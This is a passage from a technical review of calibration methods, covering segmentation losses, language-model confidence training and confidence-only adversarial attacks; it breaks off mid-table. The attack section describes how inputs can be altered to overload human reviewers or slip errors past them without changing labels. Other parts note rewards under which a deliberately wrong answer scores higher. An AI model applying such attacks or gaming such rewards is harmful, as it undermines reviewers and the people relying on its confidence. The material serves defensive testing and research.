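| Kidney tumours | 0.171 / 0.859 | 0.145 / 0.859 | 0.131 / 0.863 | 0.109 / 0.860 |

Hard bins did about as well as temperature scaling. Soft bins did better on all four datasets but significantly reduced the Dice score on three. On the heart scans, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 steadily improved calibration. The Dice score fell only at the highest weight with hard bins, but it fell noticeably from $\lambda=1$ upwards with soft bins, for which Barfoot and colleagues advise a smaller weight.

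The new losses are trained to reduce ACE and also tested on it, which favours them. ECE did not improve significantly on the abdominal or kidney scans. The training term can also worsen calibration on scans that lack one of the classes, because it softens probabilities near the decision boundary even when the class is absent. More than half of the kidney scans contain no cyst, and soft bins raised the average per-scan ECE on that dataset. The increase disappeared when the test included only scans with every class present.

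### Does the term still help after temperature scaling?

In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue for calibrating a network after training, as their own method does. They say that a new loss requires retraining the network and usually lowers its accuracy somewhat, and that neither theory nor experience determines how much weight the calibration term should have. They add that a network can fit the bins used in its training term without becoming calibrated.

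In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) similarly found, from 420 trained models, that training-time calibration is not needed if the developer calibrates the model afterwards. Their study covers label smoothing, the confidence penalty and focal loss, but none of the calibration terms.

The table for Socrates Loss supports the same conclusion. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that their loss still performs better after both models have been rescaled, but temperature-scaled cross-entropy matches or beats it in four of the six cases. Socrates Loss has a clear advantage only on Food-101. Temperature scaling raised its ECE in every case, for example from 0.8 to 7.3 percent on Food-101. They say that temperature scaling was designed for overconfident models, but that can't fully explain the increase, because it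 can also correct underconfidence. The temperature may have been fitted poorly.

Some evidence favors calibration terms even when scaling is used. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, networks trained with a calibration term kept a lead of less than a point after scaling. In the comparison by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, focal loss with MDCA had a class-wise calibration error of 2.9 thousandths on CIFAR-10, against 3.3 for scaled cross-entropy, and 1.5 against 4.2 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, scaled cross-entropy was ahead, at 1.5 against 1.6. The soft-binned segmentation loss has the most consistent lead, though it somewhat reduces overlap.

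A developer with labelled data to spare should expect little benefit from the calibration term on ordinary classification. The case for it is stronger when there are no spare labels, or when other people will fine-tune the network and the correction has to be in its weights. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues make the fine-tuning argument, but acknowledge that nobody has compared fine-tuning from calibrated and uncalibrated models.

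### Natural distribution shift

All the results so far come from test data that resemble the training data. Roschewitz and colleagues studied eight tasks where the test data differed because of changes such as a new X-ray scanner, a different tissue stain or photographs from other places. They kept the strength of each regulariser fixed across the tasks, because a developer has no labelled examples of a shift that hasn't happened yet.

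Without correction after training, label smoothing combined with the confidence penalty gave the best calibrated probabilities under shift. With correction, single models were most robust when the data used to fit the correction included a few unrelated images, in this case photographs of textures. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on the original data. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model helped on both the original and shifted data, and so did averaging several networks, whichever calibration method was used. For averaged networks, calibration under shift was most robust when each network was calibrated before averaging, without the unrelated images.

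MDCA helped somewhat on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. When tested on a style absent from training, models trained with MDCA had an average ECE of 19.7 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for the best earlier method. They were still not calibrated, since their confidence was off by about 20 points on average.

Dong and colleagues show why a term computed on the training data can't be expected to do more. They consider covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. They prove that calibration carries over exactly when, at each level of confidence, the old and new inputs have the same average chance of being right. Their Expectation Consistency Loss (ECL) penalises departures from this condition:

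$$\mathrm{ECL}=\sum_{j=1}^{B}w_j\,\bigl|\bar r_j^{\text{ old}}-\bar r_j^{\text{ new}}\bigr| .$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of new inputs in confidence bin $j$, and $\bar r_j$ is the average estimated chance that the network's answer is correct for those inputs. An extra output, trained on the labelled training data, produces the estimates. If they average 0.80 for photographs and 0.55 for sketches at a confidence of about 0.8, training lowers the confidence on the doubtful sketches. The method needs inputs from the new source but no labels for them.

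The table shows ECE in percent on the new data, averaged over ten runs. The last column comes from a soft-binned term that used the new labels.

| Training data, new data and network | Cross-entropy | Soft-binned term | Temperature scaling | ECL | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digit sets, SVHN, LeNet | 61.9 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| Other PACS styles, photographs, ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
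| ImageNet, sketches, large ViT | 55.8 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Neither the soft-binned term nor temperature scaling made much difference when it used only the original data. ECL made a large difference and changed accuracy by at most about two points in either direction. But its extra output was trained without labels from the new source, so its estimates there are extrapolations, and the remaining error on SVHN is still large. Each new source also requires its own unlabelled data and another round of training. Socrates Loss has no results under shift, and Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues list this as an open question.

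### A checklist for clean data

Before accepting a model trained with a calibration term, a developer can check the following on test data that played no part in training or tuning:

- Accuracy is within the limit set in advance, in every run and not only on average.
- ECE is low with both equal-width and equal-count bins, and the Brier score has not become worse.
- The best temperature, fitted on validation data, is close to 1. A value well below 1 means the term has made the model underconfident.
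- The model beats temperature-scaled cross-entropy by more than the variation between runs.
- Calibration also holds for each important class, or for each scan in segmentation.

If a model passes, its confidence matches its accuracy on average for inputs from the same source as the test set. Its confidence can still be wrong by tens of percentage points on inputs from a new source, and a good score on clean data doesn't show that its confidence will be reliable on inputs that someone has altered to change it.

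## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

An image classifier gives one probability for each class, so its confidence is easy to read. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can word the same answer in many ways. Developers can read its confidence from token probabilities, from agreement between sampled answers, or from a confidence figure that the model writes. Training can calibrate one of these measures and leave the others badly calibrated.

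### Where to read the confidence

Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single token. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, its probabilities for A, B, C and D, rescaled to sum to one, play the role of softmax outputs. For longer answers, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens $y_i$ in the response to a question $q$:

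$$\mathrm{conf}(y)=\prod_{i}\pi(y_i\mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}) .$$

The product of a model's token probabilities is the probability of one exact wording. A model that writes "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.3 gives the answer Paris 80 percent of the time, which is more than either wording's probability.

Sampling avoids that problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample several responses to the same question, use another language model to reduce each to a short answer, and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If eight out of ten responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.8. The method takes a lot of compute because every question needs several responses.

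Verbal confidence is a number that the model writes next to its answer, such as "70%". Obtaining it requires only one response and no access to the model's probabilities. But ordinary training does nothing to make the number match the model's accuracy.

### How later training disturbs calibration

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Its training loss, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, and its token probabilities are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

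Nakkiran and colleagues explain why agreement between samples can be calibrated too. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time on certain questions, but that answer is correct for only 60 percent of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the cross-entropy. If this adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. It is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

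Part of this argument is conjecture, but experiments on four datasets, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, support it. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any response style.

Preference training adjusts a model with pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the poor calibration that results from this training to preference collapse. If 70 percent of people prefer one response, training tends to push the model's preference for it well above 70 percent. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the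 model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The four preference-trained models they tested had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 14.2 and 20.1 percent.

Reasoning models usually go through another kind of reinforcement learning, in which a response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of confidence. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

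Verbal confidence can become worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones even when its ECE improves. On five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B's verbal confidence from 43.5 to 37.2 percent, but only because accuracy rose from 46.4 to 57.4 percent. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.61 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

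Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report an even clearer case in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. After training that rewarded only correctness, their model had an accuracy of 63 percent, an ECE of 37 percent and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would have if it claimed certainty in every answer.

The probability of the answer token is still a poor guide to correctness when a model reasons before answering. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95 to nearly 100 percent of the responses, the answer token had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token's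 probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and gives little information about whether that option is right. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can't fix this, because it can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and hardly any of them have moderate confidence.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues start from a model that has already been through preference training, since developers often have access only to that final version. In their theory, the threshold is the accuracy of the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is in the "calibratable regime" and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the "non-calibratable regime", where some calibration error must remain.

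To measure how far a model is from this ideal, they compare the two models' probabilities, $p_j$ and $p_j^*$, over the $k$ options:

$$\mathrm{TCE}=E_x\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|p_j^*(x)-p_j(x)\bigr| .$$

The class-wise ECE is never larger than this target calibration error (TCE). Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for any accuracy, some model has a TCE of at most twice the distance between that accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold is 60 percent, for example, some model with 55 percent accuracy has a class-wise ECE of at most 0.10. The result shows only that such a model exists, so it does not limit the error of any particular model.

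The two regimes are best read as describing what a given network and training method reach in practice. The threshold can't be a mathematical limit on calibration because, as shown earlier, a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, and this need not change any of its answers. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding the threshold for a given architecture is an open problem.

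Their first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary fine-tuning on questions with known answers, using the cross-entropy of the correct letter as the loss. Adding an explicit calibration term made little difference, so the improvement again comes from training on a proper score.

The second method, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the words of the question. This raises accuracy but damages calibration, so RCFT adds a calibration term. In each epoch, the algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and measures the accuracy of each bin. That accuracy becomes the target for the chosen option, and the term penalises the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the targets. For example, if questions with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.6, the target is 0.6. Training without the term gave 90 percent accuracy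 but poor calibration, while a model trained with the term alone guessed at random, with 25 percent accuracy and near-zero ECE.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, and tested on 2,000 others from the same datasets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Each cell gives ECE, then accuracy, in percent. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

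| Model and test questions | After preference training | Temperature scaled | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, same sources | 19.5 / 62.3 | 11.3 | 2.4 / 64.1 | 9.0 / 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, ARC | 12.1 / 78.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 / 80.0 | 8.1 / 79.9 |
| Vicuna-7B, same sources | 14.2 / 43.4 | 6.0 | 3.8 / 44.8 | 4.7 / 60.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, ARC | 8.5 / 52.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 / 61.7 | 6.7 / 60.4 |
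| Olmo 2-7B, same sources | 15.6 / 62.1 | 6.7 | 5.4 / 66.1 | 9.9 / 85.1 |
| Olmo 2-7B, ARC | 13.3 / 66.4 | 11.6 | 2.3 / 70.9 | 7.8 / 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B, same sources | 20.1 / 63.3 | 8.0 | 6.5 / 65.1 | 9.8 / 83.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 13.2 / 75.7 | 9.9 | 4.2 / 78.6 | 7.3 / 77.7 |

CFT improved calibration in every row and slightly raised accuracy in most. It also kept most of the benefit of preference training: GPT-4 rated the CFT models' responses better than those of the original models in 46 to 62 percent of cases. RCFT's large accuracy gains did not extend to ARC, where it was about as accurate as CFT but less well calibrated.

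Temperature scaling is still competitive with CFT. On ARC, it had a lower ECE for two of the four models. On questions from the training sources, it had a lower class-wise calibration error for all four. For Olmo, for example, the error was 3.6 percent with temperature scaling and 8.0 percent with CFT.

Yaldiz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on answers alone calibrates a model. Training on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 16.8 to 6.0 percent. This seems to conflict with the finding, mentioned earlier under label smoothing, that supervised fine-tuning damages calibration. The results probably differ because these models were already overconfident and the training targets were single answer tokens. However, the model learns to answer without reasoning, and its accuracy was 81.3 percent, compared with 83.8 percent after GRPO.

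### A token-level term in preference training

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to prevent the damage during preference training instead of repairing it afterwards. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

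where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ is a constant. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. Doubling the probability of both responses leaves the loss unchanged, so DPO does not control how large the probabilities become.

CATTO adds a calibration term for each of the $T$ tokens in a response:

$$L_{\text{cal}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\tilde z_t(1-c_t)+(1-\tilde z_t)c_t\bigr],\qquad \tilde z_t=\operatorname{logistic}(p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{rival}}) .$$

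Here $c_t$ is the model's confidence in its top token, $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability of the token that appears in the training text, and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the largest probability of any other token. $\tilde z_t$ is a smooth stand-in for correctness. For example, if the true token has probability 0.6 and its rival 0.3, $\tilde z_t$ is 0.57. The full loss is $L_{\text{DPO}}$ plus $\lambda$ times the terms for the two responses, with $1-\tilde z_t$ replacing $\tilde z_t$ for the rejected response.

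Parikh and colleagues derive the term from the average of $|c_t-Z_t|$, where $Z_t$ is 1 for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one. They show that this average is an upper bound on ECE and conclude that the optimum matches confidence to the probability of being correct. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the absolute difference is not a proper score. With $\tilde z_t$ held fixed, the term is linear in $c_t$ with slope $1-2\tilde z_t$, so its minimum is at one end of the range, not at $\tilde z_t$. On the preferred response, the term therefore raises confidence wherever the top token is correct and lowers it wherever the top token is wrong. This helps to separate right from wrong predictions, but it doesn't ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.7 are correct 70 percent of the time.

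The experiments used Qwen3-4B on text classification and multiple-choice tasks, with reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives ECE and accuracy in percent, averaged over five random splits. The label-smoothed model had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

| Dataset | Label smoothing | DPO | DPO, then RCFT | DPO with CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 16.2 / 63.9 | 19.4 / 65.4 | 15.3 / 64.6 | 15.1 / 64.1 |
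| SNLI | 21.4 / 73.2 | 26.7 / 75.4 | 22.9 / 72.1 | 19.1 / 78.5 |
| ANLI | 15.8 / 71.9 | 24.7 / 72.0 | 23.7 / 72.1 | 22.5 / 72.5 |
| TLDR | 27.7 / 62.8 | 28.5 / 63.9 | 27.6 / 63.7 | 26.0 / 64.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.2 / 70.9 | 25.9 / 73.4 | 24.8 / 73.5 | 23.3 / 73.1 |

CATTO lowered the ECE of DPO on all five datasets with little loss of accuracy, but the resulting models' confidence still differed from their accuracy by 15 to 26 points on average. Label smoothing did much better on ANLI. The comparison also lacks a standard baseline, DPO followed by temperature scaling. Parikh and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the model without preference training, and sampled its answers, so its accuracy changed as well.

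CATTO has a clearer advantage in choosing between answers. When its developers sampled eight responses and kept the one with the highest confidence, accuracy on SNLI was 82.8 percent with CATTO and 68.5 percent with plain DPO. This is consistent with a term in the training objective that separates right from wrong predictions. CATTO also needs almost no more computation than DPO, while RCFT took 18 to 39 times as much as DPO.

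### Scoring rules as rewards

Reinforcement learning can train verbal confidence directly, because the reward can depend on the number that the model writes. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2 .$$

Take an answer that is right 70 percent of the time. The expected reward is

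$$0.7\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-0.3\,q^2=0.49-(q-0.7)^2 ,$$

which is highest at $q=0.7$.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

When a model has a 70% chance of being right, claiming certainty instead of stating 70% confidence raises its reward by 0.09 if the answer is right but lowers it by 0.51 if the answer is wrong. If the reward depended only on correctness, both statements would earn 0.7 on average, so training would not favor the honest one.

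The reward also favours the answer most likely to be right, because the highest expected reward for an answer that is right with probability $p$ is $p^2$. With the squared gap alone, the highest expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, or −0.21 at $p=0.7$, so a model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which scores 0. The correctness part of the reward removes this incentive.

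Combining a reward for correctness with a calibration penalty discourages deliberately wrong answers only if the penalty is not too strong. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has a best expected reward of $p-\lambda p(1-p)$. At $\lambda=2$, an answer with a 40 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. Any weight above 1 makes the deliberately wrong answer score better on some questions.

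The logarithmic score has the same problem even at a weight of 1, because its penalties have no upper limit. When it is added to the correctness reward, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$. Damani and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends to other bounded proper scores with a suitable weight, but not to the logarithmic score.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic score safely by separating the answer from the confidence. The model writes an answer, which training treats as fixed. It then writes an integer from 0 to 10, which the algorithm converts to a confidence $q$. The reward is $\ln q$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong, with $q$ kept slightly away from 0 and 1. Only the confidence tokens receive a training signal, so the model can't gain by answering badly.

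The training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with GRPO to predict the probability of random events became highly overconfident, even with a logarithmic reward, while models trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the step in which GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group.

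For example, suppose an event occurs 70 percent of the time, and a group contains the predictions 0.79 and 0.81. When the event occurs, the reward for 0.81 is 0.025 higher than for 0.79. When it does not, the reward for 0.81 is 0.10 lower. On average 0.81 gets less reward, so training should lower the prediction. But dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the two differences equally large. Because 0.81 gets the higher reward 70 percent of the time, training then raises the prediction.

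### Results on factual questions and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a modified version of GRPO. Their main task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The new tasks in the table are six other datasets of factual, scientific, commonsense and mathematical questions. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

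| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | New tasks accuracy | New tasks ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Correctness reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

A similar experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems lowered ECE from 26 to 10 percent with almost the same accuracy (72.7 versus 72.9 percent). The separate classifier also reached an ECE of 10 percent, but it requires running two large models.

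RLCR models write an analysis of their own uncertainty before they state a confidence. To find out whether the analysis or the reward caused the improvement, Damani and colleagues tested each without the other. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 9 percent. The model trained for correctness alone had an ECE of 34 percent even when it wrote the analysis, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

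Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. ECE fell from 34.6 to 2.3 percent and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. A classifier that used the model's internal activations had a slightly better ECE (1.9 percent) but a worse AUROC (0.82). On QAMPARI, where each question has several answers, ECE fell from 53.2 to 8.2 percent and accuracy fell from 25.5 to 24.8 percent.

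The method worked less well on some other models. It lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 53.3 to 14.8 percent for Qwen2.5-3B, from 36.2 to 13.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 32.1 to 9.2 percent for Gemma-2-9B. The classifier had a lower ECE for all three.

### The cost in accuracy

Later comparisons found that RLCR reduced accuracy more than Damani and colleagues had reported. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and tested it on AIME24, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for a GRPO model that also stated its confidence. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Across five benchmarks, the RLCR model was 0.9 points less accurate than that GRPO model and 3.9 points less accurate than a GRPO model that did not have to state its confidence, which suggests that asking for a confidence itself lowers accuracy somewhat.

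*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) varied the weight of the squared gap and found a trade-off between accuracy and ECE, with no weight that consistently improved both. It proposes the weaker requirement that the model be more confident in partial solutions that are more likely to lead to a correct answer.

Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a conflict between gradients. If confidence and correctness tend to rise together, an update that makes correct responses more likely also raises confidence, whereas calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. Their proof does not account for the fact that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

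Their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives the reasoning and the confidence figure separate rewards and applies each reward only to its own tokens. The reward for the figure is

$$R_{\text{conf}}=-\bigl|q-\bigl(\lambda\bar c+(1-\lambda)c\bigr)\bigr| ,$$

where $\bar c$ is the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. This share is a less noisy target than a single right or wrong. Over the five benchmarks, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8 percent and an ECE of 12.8 percent, compared with 56.5 and 13.9 percent for RLCR. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and ECE rose to 25.8 percent.

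The absolute difference is again a weakness. Suppose six of eight attempts are correct and $\lambda=0.5$. The target is then 0.875 for the correct attempts and 0.375 for the others. A model that can't tell them apart gets the highest average reward by stating 0.875, although its accuracy is 0.75. With a squared difference, stating 0.75 would be best. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence is calibrated, but their proof assumes a strictly proper score, and this reward isn't one.

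Yaldiz and colleagues apply the same separation to token probabilities. GRPO trains the reasoning, and a cross-entropy loss trains the answer token. The target for the answer token is full confidence in the chosen option if the answer is right, and equal probability for all options if it is wrong. Equal probabilities keep the chosen option from becoming less likely than the others, which would make the answer contradict the reasoning. They also leave the model somewhat overconfident. If an answer is right 70 percent of the time, the loss is lowest at a confidence of $0.7+0.3\times0.25=0.775$ with four options and 0.85 with two.

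The table lists their Qwen3-8B results as ECE followed by accuracy in percent. They trained one model on CommonsenseQA and another on OpenAI's content-moderation data, and tested each on one additional dataset.

| Test data | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO with calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.8 / 80.5 | 6.0 / 81.3 | 14.8 / 83.8 | 10.6 / 82.4 |
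| OpenBookQA (new) | 7.2 / 91.6 | 4.3 / 91.8 | 4.9 / 94.4 | 1.8 / 95.6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.3 / 81.8 | 3.9 / 88.1 | 10.7 / 88.8 | 7.1 / 88.5 |
| XSTest moderation (new) | 15.5 / 83.6 | 6.8 / 86.8 | 13.5 / 86.2 | 6.4 / 88.7 |

Other work from 2026 changes what the reward compares. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains models to rank correct responses above wrong ones, and reports accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's on two Qwen2.5-Math models. Good ranking helps with choosing between responses, but a model can rank them perfectly and still state confidence that is far too high. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score and has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer.

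### Transfer to new tasks

Calibration training usually helps on tasks the model did not train on, but the remaining error can be large. RLCR's ECE was 3 percent on HotpotQA and 21 percent on the six new datasets. Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question, which should total at most 1. The sums approximately met this limit on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other datasets.

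Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that training on TriviaQA improved calibration on one new task but not on another. The model's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 44.8 to 11.5 percent. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE rose slightly, from 28.2 to 29.3 percent, but its AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64. The classifier had done better than the model on TriviaQA but did worse on both new tasks, with an ECE of 21.0 percent on the medical questions and 48.2 percent on CommonsenseQA.

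When Parikh and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on five other datasets, CATTO had the lowest ECE on all five. But its accuracy was only 17 to 40 percent, so low that having better calibration than the other methods is of little use. On ANLI, which has three classes, its accuracy was 37 percent, barely better than guessing.

### Errors hidden by the average

A low ECE on a mixed set of questions can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a model states 0.70 confidence on every question in a set that is half medical and half history, and gets 55 percent of the medical questions and 85 percent of the history questions right. Its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident by 15 points on medical questions and underconfident by 15 points on history questions.

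Developers can find such errors by measuring calibration for each subject, but only if they know which subjects to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for the groups automatically. For each input $x$, they estimate

$$\delta(x)=E[c-z\mid x],$$

the average of correctness minus confidence. A negative value means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. A single answer is too noisy to reveal this, so they average over similar inputs. A small network learns which inputs to treat as similar, by looking for groupings in which the local averages are far from zero. A penalty prevents groups so small that they reflect only chance. In a synthetic test with known errors, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

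Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied the method to 12 base models on four datasets, for a total of 48 combinations. In 18 of them, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. Those regions contained 41 percent of the test examples on average. In several model families, the variation between inputs grew with model size.

Temperature scaling can't correct opposite errors at the same confidence, because it changes both in the same direction. In these tests it improved overall calibration but often worsened it on inputs where the model was already well calibrated. Adjusting each confidence by the local estimate reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions.

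These results cover only base models and right-or-wrong outcomes. The training studies above mainly report averages over whole datasets, so it is unclear whether their objectives remove regional errors or merely cancel them out in the average. A developer can check this by applying the same search to the trained model's answers on held-out questions.

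## Testing a model with attacks that change confidence but not the label

The checks described so far use unaltered inputs. Running confidence attacks on a trained model measures how much its calibration depends on the inputs being unaltered.

### The threat model

If the model gives the original input $x$ the label $k$, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ under two constraints:

$$\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \hat y(x+\delta)=\hat y(x)=k .$$

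The size limit $\varepsilon$ usually caps the change to each pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), but sometimes it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the $\ell_2$ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 lets each value change by up to about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the output, which may be the full set of probabilities or just the label. Some attacks also require the true label of each input, which an attacker may not have.

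The attacker wants either to overload human reviewers or to get errors past them. As an example of overloading, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who makes a hospital's model uncertain about every patient's data, causing the hospital to run needless further tests.

Neither aim strictly requires true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, imagine an attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender. The attacker would do this by raising the model's confidence in every approval and lowering it in every refusal, without needing to know who will default.

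The attacker can also be the model's owner. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an institution that lowers its model's confidence for chosen groups of inputs, so that it can discriminate while appearing cautious. The model's accuracy stays high. The paper proposes a cryptographic audit of calibration error, which works only if the reference data cover those groups. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) presents attacks on systems that decide whether a model or an expert should handle each input. The attacks in the rest of this section change only the model's inputs.

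### Why accuracy monitoring misses the attack

A confidence attack doesn't change the predicted labels, so accuracy stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example lowers accuracy by pushing the input across the decision boundary, where the top two classes tie, so that the label changes. The input may end up just past the boundary with low confidence, and a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would then catch it. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that a confidence attack can use smaller changes because it never crosses the boundary. It can also succeed partially, because it does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction has higher confidence than one correct prediction.

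### The first attack

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method ACE, for "attack on confidence estimation". It lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, using a single gradient step:

$$\tilde x=\begin{cases}x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x z)&\text{if the prediction is correct}\\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x z)&\text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the model's confidence in its predicted label. If the step changes the label, the algorithm halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step size works, it returns the original image.

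They measured the damage with selective risk, the error rate among the predictions a user accepts when accepting only the most confident ones. Averaging this rate over every possible share of accepted predictions gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The table shows white-box results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the Brier score summed over all classes.

| Size limit ε | Accuracy | AURC | Brier score |
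|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.34 |
| 0.00005 | 76.0% | 0.086 | 0.37 |
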